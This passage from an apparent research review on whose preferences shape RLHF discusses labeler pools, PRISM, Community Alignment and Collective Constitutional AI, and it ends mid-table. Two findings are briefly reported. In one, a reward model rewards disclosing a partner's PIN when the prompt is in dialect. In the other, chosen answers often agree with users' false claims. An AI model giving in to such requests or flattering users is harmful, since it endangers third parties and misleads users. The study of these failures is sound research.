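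Real ratings show a milder version of the same problem. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one pairwise vote per person, trained on those votes and used other people's ratings to measure each group's satisfaction. The groups overlapped and were defined by traits such as age, coffee expertise and working from home. Training one policy for everybody raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. For the worst-served group, the distortion was 1.28 under NLHF, compared with 1.12 for choosing coffees at random.

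Their own method, which serves a different mix depending on a user's groups, reduced it to 1.08. The developer must choose the groups in advance and know each person's membership both in training and in use. On the car question, the method could mean arguing for closure when talking to city-centre residents and against it when talking to suburban ones. Many people would find that manipulative, and neither group would learn more about the other.

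### What pairwise votes leave out

The proportional rule also lacks information about how strongly people feel. In the example where every comparison splits 50–50, it gives all answers the same probability, whether the special answer is a matter of taste or the only one that lets disabled residents reach the centre. A developer could ask people how much they care, but people would then have a reason to exaggerate. Repeating the same comparison with the same person might help, since people who care less should change their answers more often, though confusion can also cause such changes.

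A more basic problem arises when a group's preferred answer is missing from the candidates. If exemptions are not among the candidates in the 60–40 city, the 40% who rank them first will vote for the present rules over full closure. Under the proportional rule, 40% of answers will then favor the present rules, although nobody ranks those rules first.

Pairwise calibration has a similar problem with rare answers, because Halpern and colleagues measure the error on pairs of answers that the base model writes. If the base model takes a stance in 1% of its answers, only about 2% of pairs compare that stance with another. Reward functions that ignored a 40% minority's votes on all those pairs would add just 0.003 to the average squared error, so training puts little pressure on them to change. If nobody in the labeler pool holds a view, the votes provide no basis for assigning it a share.

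## PRISM and earlier labeler pools: who gives the feedback

The make-up of the labeler pool limits every method of preference training, and the pools behind two influential early datasets were small.

### Two pools from 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI to write and rank answers for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text and rank answers, with a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own choices. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, with a flexible cutoff of 6 out of 7. Finally, they listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. For legal reasons, OpenAI could not select people by demographic group.

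Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. With so few respondents, one person shifts a figure by more than five percentage points, and the labelers who did not respond may have differed from those who did.

Two labelers chose the same answer about 73% of the time. If every comparison split people in the same proportion, that split would be about 84–16. Two random people agree only 52% of the time on a question that splits people 60–40, so most of the comparisons were probably less divisive than the car question. About 8% of the reward model's training prompts asked for an opinion, and about 1% asked for a moral judgement. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so the reward model usually learned from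 one person's view on a contested prompt.

The researchers also tested whether the reward model had only learned the preferences of the labelers it was trained on. Reward models trained on four fifths of the labelers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers in the training set. The drop is small, but all of these labelers had passed the same screening, so the test provides little evidence about how well the models would predict the wider public's choices.

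Anthropic recruited differently, collecting most of its roughly 160,000 comparisons from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The researchers also tried international workers, but spot-checks suggested that their data were worse. They then reviewed the 20 or so most active workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They did not select for agreement, and they let workers use their own sense of what was helpful or harmful.

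The researchers and the workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. InstructGPT's 73% measures agreement among labelers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports secondhand that Anthropic's labelers were largely white. Choosing people for their written English may also have favoured the well educated.

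### What outsiders know about newer pools

Outsiders seem to know less about the people who give feedback on current models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) report limited visibility into who labels most of the datasets used to train reward models. They list three exceptions: limited documentation of open datasets, technical reports for some models, and general surveys of crowd workers. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) examined how developers describe their labelers' role. The company papers on RLHF that he could classify date from 2019 to 2022, and he found that technical reports often leave the reasons for their choices partly or wholly unstated.

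Ordinary users may now be part of the pool. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two answers, and they presume that such choices help train later reward models. If so, the pool could be far larger than 40 people, but it would include only ChatGPT users who choose to respond.

A city council that wanted to use a model in a consultation on the car ban would need to know how many people had judged the model's answers, where they lived, which languages they spoke and how the developer had chosen them. It would also need to know how many people judged each comparison and how many of the judgements came from other models. The council could find most of this information for InstructGPT, but probably not for a leading model of 2026.

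### Reward models and African American Language

Outsiders can test reward models even without knowing who labeled the data. Mire and colleagues tested 17 on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and sounds, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada.

The researchers started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, almost all in what they call White Mainstream English. Two rule-based programs translated the prompts and answers into African American Language, one by changing the grammar and the other by changing the spelling to reflect pronunciation. The researchers then counted how often each reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score.

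All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL versions. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and by seven at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a reward model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored an answer that gave the number higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The reward models also scored the AAL version of an answer 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations lower than the mainstream version. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts from social media and other sources, however, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts were not answers to prompts, so they are an imperfect test, but the contrast suggests that awkward translation caused some of the bias against the translated answers.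 In an earlier validation, AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated the naturalness of the second program's translations at only 3 out of 5.

Even when the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models preferred a reply in mainstream English. It is less clear that this preference is harmful, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

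The drop in accuracy is the most worrying result, because a model trained on these scores could be less helpful and less safe for people who write in AAL. This result also depends on the translations, and on the assumption that the preferred answer is still the better one after translation. The researchers think a shortage of AAL in the training data explains part of the drop, but nobody has shown that labelers who speak AAL would have prevented it.

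### How PRISM links ratings to people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to record who gave each piece of feedback. (Hannah Rose Kirk, the first author, is a different person from the Kirk of the earlier study of how RLHF affects diversity.) In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 English-speaking adults, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. They set quotas of at least 300 people for the United Kingdom and the United States and matched those samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. They ran 33 national studies for the rest of the world, with quotas that gave each region similar representation.

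Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a language model should behave. Most then held six conversations with models: two on any topic, two on something important to the participant, and two on something people in the participant's community would dispute. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation.

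A pseudonymous identifier links every rating to the participant's profile. If participants divided 60–40 on the car question, a researcher could check whether the 40% were mostly older, or mostly from particular countries. In a small real example from the dataset, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Even when their prompts matched in this way, people differed in which answers they preferred, so the differences did not come only from asking about different things.

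People with different backgrounds also raised different subjects. Women and non-binary people asked more about gender than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people in any other region. After controlling for the type of conversation, 11% of the links tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. If labelers write the prompts, the choice of labelers can therefore affect which questions a reward model is trained on.

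Participants widely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, with ratings that averaged 54 and spread widely in both directions.

### When the people change, so does the winning model

Kirk and colleagues then ranked the 21 models by how often their answers beat those of other models, using a method related to Google's PageRank that gives more weight to wins against strong models. The ranking depended on whose ratings they used. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when they counted only US participants, while a small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia and a small Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. It also depended on the subject, since Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies and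 poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

Some of these shifts may be noise. When the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, the scores of the top ten models overlapped heavily, and each region had far fewer participants than the whole dataset. The ratings also partly reflected style, with longer answers scoring higher and refusals lower, although the measured style features explained only 6% of the variation.

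PRISM's last experiment bears most directly on minorities. It let a random group of participants choose one model for everybody, based on the group's average ratings, and measured how satisfied the population would be with the choice. PRISM repeated this many times with representative groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

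Small groups were more likely to choose a model that people rated poorly. In the US sample, groups of 100 men chose worse models for the population than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better models for the population as a whole than representative groups did, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups. But the models they chose were worse for people who were not white.

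Participants rated even the most popular model in the US sample highest only 45% of the time when it was among the models answering. But the experiment concerns a choice between finished models, so it does not measure how much a single model would change if a different group supplied its training data.

### People missing from PRISM

PRISM includes only people who speak English, are over 18 and do paid tasks online. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the participants are still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and that the two national samples give more weight to countries already prominent in AI research. Some countries had very few eligible workers.

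The census matching also covers only age, ethnicity and gender. A sample can match the United States on all three and still contain too few people who are poor, devout or rural. The standard background questions don't cover disability, so a researcher could not use them to find out how disabled participants felt about an answer on the car ban. Everyone in the sample could choose only between answers that the models wrote.

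### What reweighting can repair

Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from groups it underrepresents. Ouyang and colleagues suggest something similar for labelers from a minority when a text particularly affects that minority. The cost of weighting is greater uncertainty, which survey statisticians express as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Here w_i is the weight of person i. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but only 2 of 40 labelers. To give the group a 20% share, each of the two needs a weight of 4 and each of the other 38 a weight of about 0.84. The formula gives 1,600 / (32 + 27), or about 27, so the estimate for the whole population is about as precise as one from 27 equally weighted people.

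The estimate for the group itself is much less precise. The table shows the effective sample size and the standard error of the group's own vote share, assuming the group is evenly divided.

| Group members among 40 labelers | Weight of each | Effective sample | Standard error for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 40 | 18 points |
| 4 | 2 | 36 | 25 points |
| 2 | 4 | 27 | 35 points |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 50 points |
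| 0 | none possible | – | – |

With two members, there is an even chance that both take the same side on cars, and the divided group then looks unanimous in the weighted vote. If one of them changes sides, the overall result moves ten points, enough to turn 60–40 into 50–50.

Collecting more labels from the same two people teaches a reward model more about them but little about anyone else in their group. If InstructGPT's labelers had shared the work equally, two of them would have ranked about 1,700 prompts between them. Uneven workloads also reduce the effective number of labelers. By the same formula, when some 20 workers produced 80% of Anthropic's data, that number could not have been much above 31, however many people supplied the rest.

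Reweighting the responses cannot represent a group with no labelers. If the missing group is a fifth of the population and everyone else splits 60–40 in favour of closure, true support could be anywhere between 48% and 68%, depending on the missing group's views.

Weighting also assumes that the labelers from a group resemble its members who weren't hired, which is doubtful when the labelers are all online freelancers with good English. A better remedy is to recruit more people from small groups and then give each of them less weight. A representative sample of 300 would include only about six members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, so an estimate of that group's opinion would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Recruiting 100 members would reduce the error to five points, and weighting would still limit the group to 2% of the total.

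### Simulated labelers

Imitating labelers with a language model is much cheaper than recruiting real ones. Coyne notes that in early studies, training on a model's judgements did as well as training on people's, or better, on benchmarks. But such benchmarks measure the general quality of answers, not whether a simulated opponent of the car ban objects for the same reasons as real opponents.

The 2025 and 2026 evidence on opinions is mixed at best. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer in the roles of many different people, its answers matched surveys poorly. Wu, Chen and colleagues' generated perspectives did better than simple prompts but may be stereotypes. Suh and colleagues needed real respondents' answers for their fine-tuning.

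Simulated labelers also share their mistakes, because the same model plays all of them. If the errors of n labelers have a correlation of ρ with one another, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / ( 1 + (n − 1) · ρ )

If simulated labelers have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand of them provide about as much information as ten independent people, and adding more barely changes that. The 0.1 is an illustration, and the true figure could be higher or lower. A mistaken belief about why disabled residents oppose the ban would appear in every simulated resident.

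Simulation is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, since the researcher sets the preferences and can check whether the method recovers them. MaxMin-RLHF and the proportional method both used it for this. Its basic weakness as a substitute for a missing group is that only real members of the group can confirm its accuracy. Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM to calibrate answer-judging models against more diverse raters, which seems a better use of simulation than replacing the raters.

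### What labelers are for

Whether an unrepresentative pool is a fault depends on the labelers' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Labelers may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it. The table summarises what each role requires.

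| Role | Who should label | How to check the labels | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Compare labelers with one another | Mostly as error |
| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a representative sample | Not by agreement | As part of the result |
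| Authority | A randomly chosen, representative group | Not by agreement | As a dispute to settle by a fair rule |

InstructGPT fits the first role. Its researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases and selected labelers partly for agreement with themselves. On this account, the labelers don't need to represent the public because that was not their job. The designers are openly in charge, so the views of the minority on the car question count only if the designers happen to consider them.

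Coyne counts Anthropic's 2022 data as evidence because the workers applied their own understanding of harm. He criticises the researchers for diluting that evidence by discussing hard cases with workers in a Slack channel. But Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems, so his criticism looks weak.

Authority is the most demanding role. A lone labeler has none, in Coyne's view. A group could acquire it if it were a random or representative selection of the public and the designers agreed to be bound by its decisions. PRISM comes closer to this than the earlier pools but still falls short, because its participants volunteered through a paid platform and no developer promised to follow their ratings. It is better understood as evidence about what people prefer. (A representative body could also write principles for a model instead of comparing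 answers, as in Collective Constitutional AI.)

Some judgements call for expertise instead. If a model recommends a dose of medicine, a few pharmacists are better judges than a perfect cross-section of the public. Adding more people can even make the majority less likely to be right. Condorcet's jury theorem shows this for independent voters who are all equally likely to be right. If each of 101 voters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if each is right only 40% of the time, as people might be about a common misconception.

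People can have expertise without professional training. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can often see harms that others miss. A wheelchair user may know that the nearest accessible bus stop is too far from the clinic, which a traffic engineer might overlook. For this purpose, having a wide range of people in the pool matters more than their exact proportions, because one labeler who spots a problem is useful even if everyone else misses it.

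The car question involves several of these roles. People who know the evidence should judge whether closure would reduce pollution, and a sample of local people should judge whether locals would find a phrase about drivers insulting. Coyne favours authority for political decisions such as whether a model should recommend closure or only describe the arguments. He leaves matters such as tone largely to the developer, whose product it is. A single request to pick the better answer mixes these judgements together, so he recommends collecting a separate label for each one, from separately chosen people.

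One of his examples of political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He would let a representative group decide, even though the question has a correct answer. Such a group could vote to keep a model silent about a settled fact, which would hurt the people who most needed the information.

Giving labelers authority also spreads responsibility. A developer could tell people harmed by a model that the public had chosen its behaviour, even though the developer had picked the labelers, written the questions and discarded inconvenient votes. Coyne considers this a serious risk and accepts that keeping responsibility with the developer is one argument for the extension role. With separate labels, somebody must also decide how much accuracy, offence and public opinion each count in the final reward. Coyne says the designers, people with relevant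 knowledge or a representative group could make this decision too.

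## Community Alignment: changing the answers that labelers choose between

Even labelers who matched the population exactly could choose only between the answers they were shown. A dataset can therefore have diverse participants and still cover a narrow range of opinions, as Wu and Bodhwani point out.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how often this happens and proposed a remedy in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. (Lily Hong Zhang is not the Zhang who proposed verbalised sampling.) In one of their examples, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, labelers cannot show that they would have preferred it.

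### What people chose and what models wrote

To describe differences in values, the researchers used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and go with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, such as environmental protection, gender equality and a say in public decisions. Zhang and colleagues treat these dimensions as the minimum a dataset should capture, since one that misses such broad differences will probably miss subtler ones too.

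The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or for help with public speaking, and 70% of the prompts tested one of the two dimensions. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose between four short answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, which also drafted the other three.

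A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. In every country, people's average scores centred near the balanced point and spread out in all directions. The countries hardly differed, which the researchers suspect is because the prompts were not political.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which newer versions have since replaced. A GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. They took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of the human scores were at least that high on both. The 41% is a share of people's average scores, not a measure of how often people liked the models' answers.

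Participants often preferred the default answer, choosing it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The researchers excluded these choices from the main scores because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the other answers, which gave one side two of the four options. But most of the excluded choices were for the models' side. Suppose someone picks the default six times, the self-expression answer three times, the balanced answer once and the survival answer twice. This person scores 0.58 without the default choices and 0.79 if they count as self-expression.

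Including the default choices shifted people's scores towards self-expression, but the scores stayed evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational values. The gap between people and models on tradition is therefore a firmer finding than the gap on self-expression.

The spread among people is also partly noise. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, and excluding the default choices would have left an average American with about three usable choices on each dimension. Three random picks give a standard error of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so people with identical views would still get quite different scores. The models' scores vary much less because they average over all the prompts. The distance between the human and model averages is therefore better evidence of a mismatch than the 41%.

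The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, when prompted in French, Italian or Portuguese. When prompted in Hindi, some of them moved towards traditional and survival values.

### Why a higher temperature does not widen the choice

Researchers usually collect candidate answers by sampling from a model several times, often at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature makes each token less predictable but, as *MaD-RL* notes, it can only push the output towards a uniform spread. A different token usually leads to another wording of the same answer. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times at temperature 1, and all four answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

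In tests at temperatures from 0 to 1, the range of values in the answers had no consistent relationship with temperature. The tests did not go above 1. Very high temperatures would produce more unusual text, but much of it would be gibberish.

Separate samples are also an inefficient way to find a rare stance. If each answer has a probability p of expressing it, the chance that at least one of n answers does so is

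1 − (1 − p)^n

On average across the models, 15% of sets of four contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer. If the chance of a single answer being of a given type were the same for every prompt, it would be about 4% for traditional answers and 8.5% for survival answers. At 4%, a labeler would have to read about 23 separate answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. The labeler would have to read even more if some prompts almost never produced one.

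### Asking for four answers at once

The remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues do this by prompting one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The model writes the answers one after another, so each can differ from the ones before it.

| Share of sets of four with at least one such answer | Separate samples | One request for four |
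|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

Coverage of secular-rational and self-expression values didn't fall. But the method works better with some models than others. On the procrastination prompt, one of GPT-4o's new answers praised slowing down and another suggested spending five minutes on the task, while Qwen2.5-72B still wrote four answers that just agreed to chat.

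The measured improvement also depends on the judge's accuracy. On answers that the researchers labeled by hand, the judge was right 80% to 84% of the time about traditional and secular-rational values, and 88% to 91% of the time about survival and self-expression. If it misclassified a fifth of all secular answers as traditional, 59% of sets with four secular answers would appear to include a traditional one. With separate samples, only 15% of sets appeared to include one, so its errors on ordinary answers were much rarer than that. But it may make more errors on the new answers, because a more varied set probably includes more borderline cases, and these errors could account for some of the rise to 60%.

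Labelers now compare answers in proportions that differ from the model's own, and Oko and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch can make RLHF serve people worse on average. The mismatch seems mild here. If 60% of sets contain one traditional answer, such answers make up 15% of the candidates, compared with about 4% of ordinary output. The loss grows with the logarithm of the ratio between these shares, and that logarithm is only about 1.3.

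### Training on the wider choice

To test whether the candidate answers affect what a model can learn, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three versions of PRISM. All three used the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. One version had answers sampled separately from Llama-3.3-70B, another had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had four answers that Llama-3.3-70B generated together.

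A GPT-4o judge, not people, labeled these data by choosing whichever answer best expressed one of the four values, as if every labeler held that value. The researchers then tried four ways of learning from the choices. Prompt steering puts ten prompts and their chosen answers into the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. DPO and GRPO both started from the fine-tuned model, and GRPO took its rewards from the judge.

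The table gives win rates for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, meaning how often the judge found its answers closer to the target value than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no change. Each cell lists results for separate samples, PRISM's original answers, and the new answers, in that order.

| Target value | Prompt steering | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
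| Secular-rational | 50 / 50 / 54% | 51 / 50 / 57% | 53 / 53 / 70% | 52 / 50 / 64% |
| Traditional | 49 / 51 / 53% | 50 / 56 / 70% | 49 / 56 / 81% | 51 / 58 / 83% |
| Self-expression | 61 / 55 / 77% | 57 / 52 / 77% | 68 / 63 / 96% | 57 / 54 / 88% |
| Survival | 40 / 49 / 43% | 47 / 61 / 74% | 51 / 62 / 81% | 49 / 65 / 80% |

The same learning methods shifted the model much further with the new answers. Results improved for every method and value except prompt steering towards survival values, where PRISM's original answers did better, although Zhang and colleagues claim an improvement in every case. A 70-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, but its win rates for secular-rational values reached only 55% to 64%. There was less to gain there because the original model already leaned towards those values.

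They also claim that the usual methods fail to learn these preferences from PRISM's original answers. This is slightly overstated, because several win rates for traditional and survival values were around 60%, well beyond the margin of error. PRISM's original answers were also shorter and came from 2023 models, so the fairest comparison is between the two sets of answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote.

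Part of the GRPO comparison is uneven because the researchers often used a stronger KL penalty with the ordinary answers. With a weaker penalty, models trained on those answers tended to collapse into refusals. Where the penalties were equal, the new answers still did much better. For traditional values, they raised the win rate from 51% to 83% for the smaller model and from 62% to 79% for the larger.

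The question was whether a model could learn a given set of preferences, even slightly mistaken ones, so using the same judge for labeling and testing is less of a problem than it seems. A bigger concern is that the models may have learned to announce a value instead of applying it. Asked about organic food, the small model steered with the new answers began "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and later called itself a critical thinker. A judge scoring answers for secular-rational values might reward those phrases regardless of the argument. When Zhang and colleagues later generated answers for human labelers, they told the model not to open with such phrases.

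Each of these models learned a single value. If a city splits 60–40 on cars, developers would still need one of the earlier methods to decide how often each view should appear. Giving labelers a wider choice of answers only ensures that their votes contain information that such a method can use.

### The released dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used the new method to collect real choices, which they released as Community Alignment. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, and in each one a labeler chose one of four answers. They told labelers to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. The 3,603 labelers lived in the same five countries as the survey participants, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of a conversation, three of the answers came from the request for diverse values and the fourth was Llama's default.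 In later turns, all four came from that request. Labelers also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of prompts and answers. This matters because one label per prompt can't show how much people disagree about that prompt. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts with one label each, and the secular answer wins 600 times. Perhaps 60% of people preferred it on every prompt, or perhaps everybody preferred it on 600 prompts and nobody did on the other 400. The labels would look the same in both cases, but the two cases call for very different models.

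Ten labels can separate those cases, though they give only a rough estimate of the split on any one prompt. If the population divides 60–40 between two answers, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, and most of the ten labelers have a one in six chance of favouring the less popular answer. The dataset is more useful for averages over many prompts. For example, ten labelers form 45 pairs, and the share of pairs who chose the same answer is an unbiased estimate of how often two people agree. Averaging this share over thousands of prompts would show quite precisely whether a model's answers vary as much as people's choices do.

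Choosing from four answers also shows which one people rank first. Kim and colleagues worked with pairwise votes, so they could only put upper limits on such first choices. The typical labeler also made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, which gives a method such as MaxMin-RLHF more evidence for sorting people into groups.

However, the repeated labels probably don't cover questions like the car ban. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the prompts that many people judged, and the researchers told it to avoid politics, human rights, physical health and several other sensitive subjects. Labelers could raise political subjects in their own prompts, but each of those prompts would normally have only one labeler. The best data on how people disagree is therefore about subjects such as travel plans and career advice.

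The labelers were also less representative than the survey participants. A commercial vendor recruited them for $28 to $90 an hour. All of them needed some English to follow the instructions, and many people over 55 needed help with the software by video call. In India, 69% were men. Among the Americans, 77% had at least a degree, and about twice as many leaned left as leaned right. The researchers identified a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

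### Later work with the dataset

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on the English part of Community Alignment. After ordinary DPO, the models fitted the choices of education groups with few labelers less well than those of larger groups, but this difference was not visible in an average over all comparisons. DPO's β controls, among other things, how sharply a difference between two answers affects the predicted choice. MixDPO replaces this single value with a range of values learned from the data. The learned range was generally widest for Community Alignment, narrower for PRISM and narrowest for Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

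The method treats a wide range as a sign that people differ in how strongly they feel. But it assumes that everyone ranks the answers in the same order and differs only in how strongly they hold that ranking, so it would treat a committed opponent of the car ban as an unreliable supporter. Its results were also mixed. Against a version with supervised fine-tuning only, the better of two variants raised one model's win rate from 36% to 48%, so it still lost more often than it won. The other model already had a 71% win rate with ordinary DPO and did not improve noticeably.

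In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on Community Alignment brings a model closer to a country's values. They compared models with profiles of national culture based on a survey of middle managers. Training on the dataset helped moderately for India and not at all for Brazil. Zhang and colleagues had found that the five countries hardly differed on everyday prompts, so the lack of improvement for Brazil may only mean that its labelers' choices contain little that is distinctively Brazilian.

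Agarwal and colleagues' own dataset takes its stances from people instead of relying on a model to produce diverse ones. They started with answers to a long-running values survey from 2,000 people in 20 countries. For each person, a language model wrote realistic dilemmas, with one reply that fitted the person's survey answers and another that took a contrasting position. Models trained on these pairs moved 16% to 28% closer to the cultural profiles of five countries. In 62% of comparisons, evaluators in India found these models more typical of their country's values than the models trained on Community Alignment. In Brazil the figure was 52%, which could be due to chance.

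Training still narrowed the results, even with better candidate answers. After DPO, the models for different countries kept only about 18% of the variation between the real national profiles, compared with 30% after supervised fine-tuning.

Offering more positions also gives labelers more chances to choose a bad one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares how much the chosen and rejected answers agree with the user in the American part of Community Alignment. When the user had made an invalid factual claim, the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 29% of pairs and less in 19%. When users made contested claims about themselves, the chosen answer agreed more in 20% of pairs and less in 35%. The samples are small (the 375 pairs with invalid claims seem to come from about 125 choices), but the results suggest that requests for diverse values need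 a check on facts.

### Views that the generating model leaves out

Zhang and colleagues consider their evidence that ordinary sampling is too narrow strong, and their evidence for the remedy weaker. That seems right, because candidates that miss even two very broad differences in values cannot be adequate. New candidates that capture those two differences may still leave out the views of, say, a religious minority or people with a rare illness. All the survey evidence also comes from five countries.

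The request for diverse values leaves one model to determine which values count as diverse. On the car question, Llama might write one answer each about clean air, shopkeepers, personal freedom and exemptions, but none that mentions a resident who needs a lift to hospital three times a week. The 60% coverage figure does not measure such gaps, because the judge can look only for values that somebody has already named. The model might also caricature an unfamiliar view. People who hold that view would then reject the answer, and their votes would look like evidence that nobody wants the view represented.

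An exploratory study before the main survey suggests a partial remedy. About 200 people in each country wrote their own ideal answers to four prompts. They also judged prepared answers to other prompts, and anyone who found none of them suitable could describe a better one. The main survey and the released dataset dropped this option, presumably because written answers are slow to collect and compare. Even a "none of these" button would let a developer see where the prepared answers had failed and ask the labelers who pressed it what was missing.

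## Collective Constitutional AI: public input through written principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave and turned the replies into written principles. A language model, rather than people, then used those principles to compare answers, so a small pool of labelers no longer set these values through its own choices.

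The training method is Constitutional AI, in which an AI judge reads a prompt, two answers and a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the answer that fits the principle better. A reward model learns from these choices, and training then continues as in RLHF.

The public can read and debate a list of principles, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this makes training with written principles more transparent than RLHF. But the judge's many choices in applying the principles are no easier to inspect than labelers' choices. The models also still learned to be helpful from labelers' comparisons.

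### From 1,127 suggestions to 75 principles

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography, but it couldn't track race. After pilot studies attracted too many spam responses, the researchers admitted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. They thought this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently read about and discussed generative AI.

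Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and any statements that were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.

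To choose among these, they first used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions. This produced two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (The sum is 1,094, which does not match the 1,002 participants.) They then scored each statement s by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | larger group, s) · P(agree | smaller group, s)

Each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. They matched that number to keep the two lists comparable and to reduce the risk of training problems. This gave a cutoff of 0.723, though they acknowledge that no true reference point existed. The table applies this cutoff to four hypothetical statements, using the real group sizes.

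| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | GAC | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
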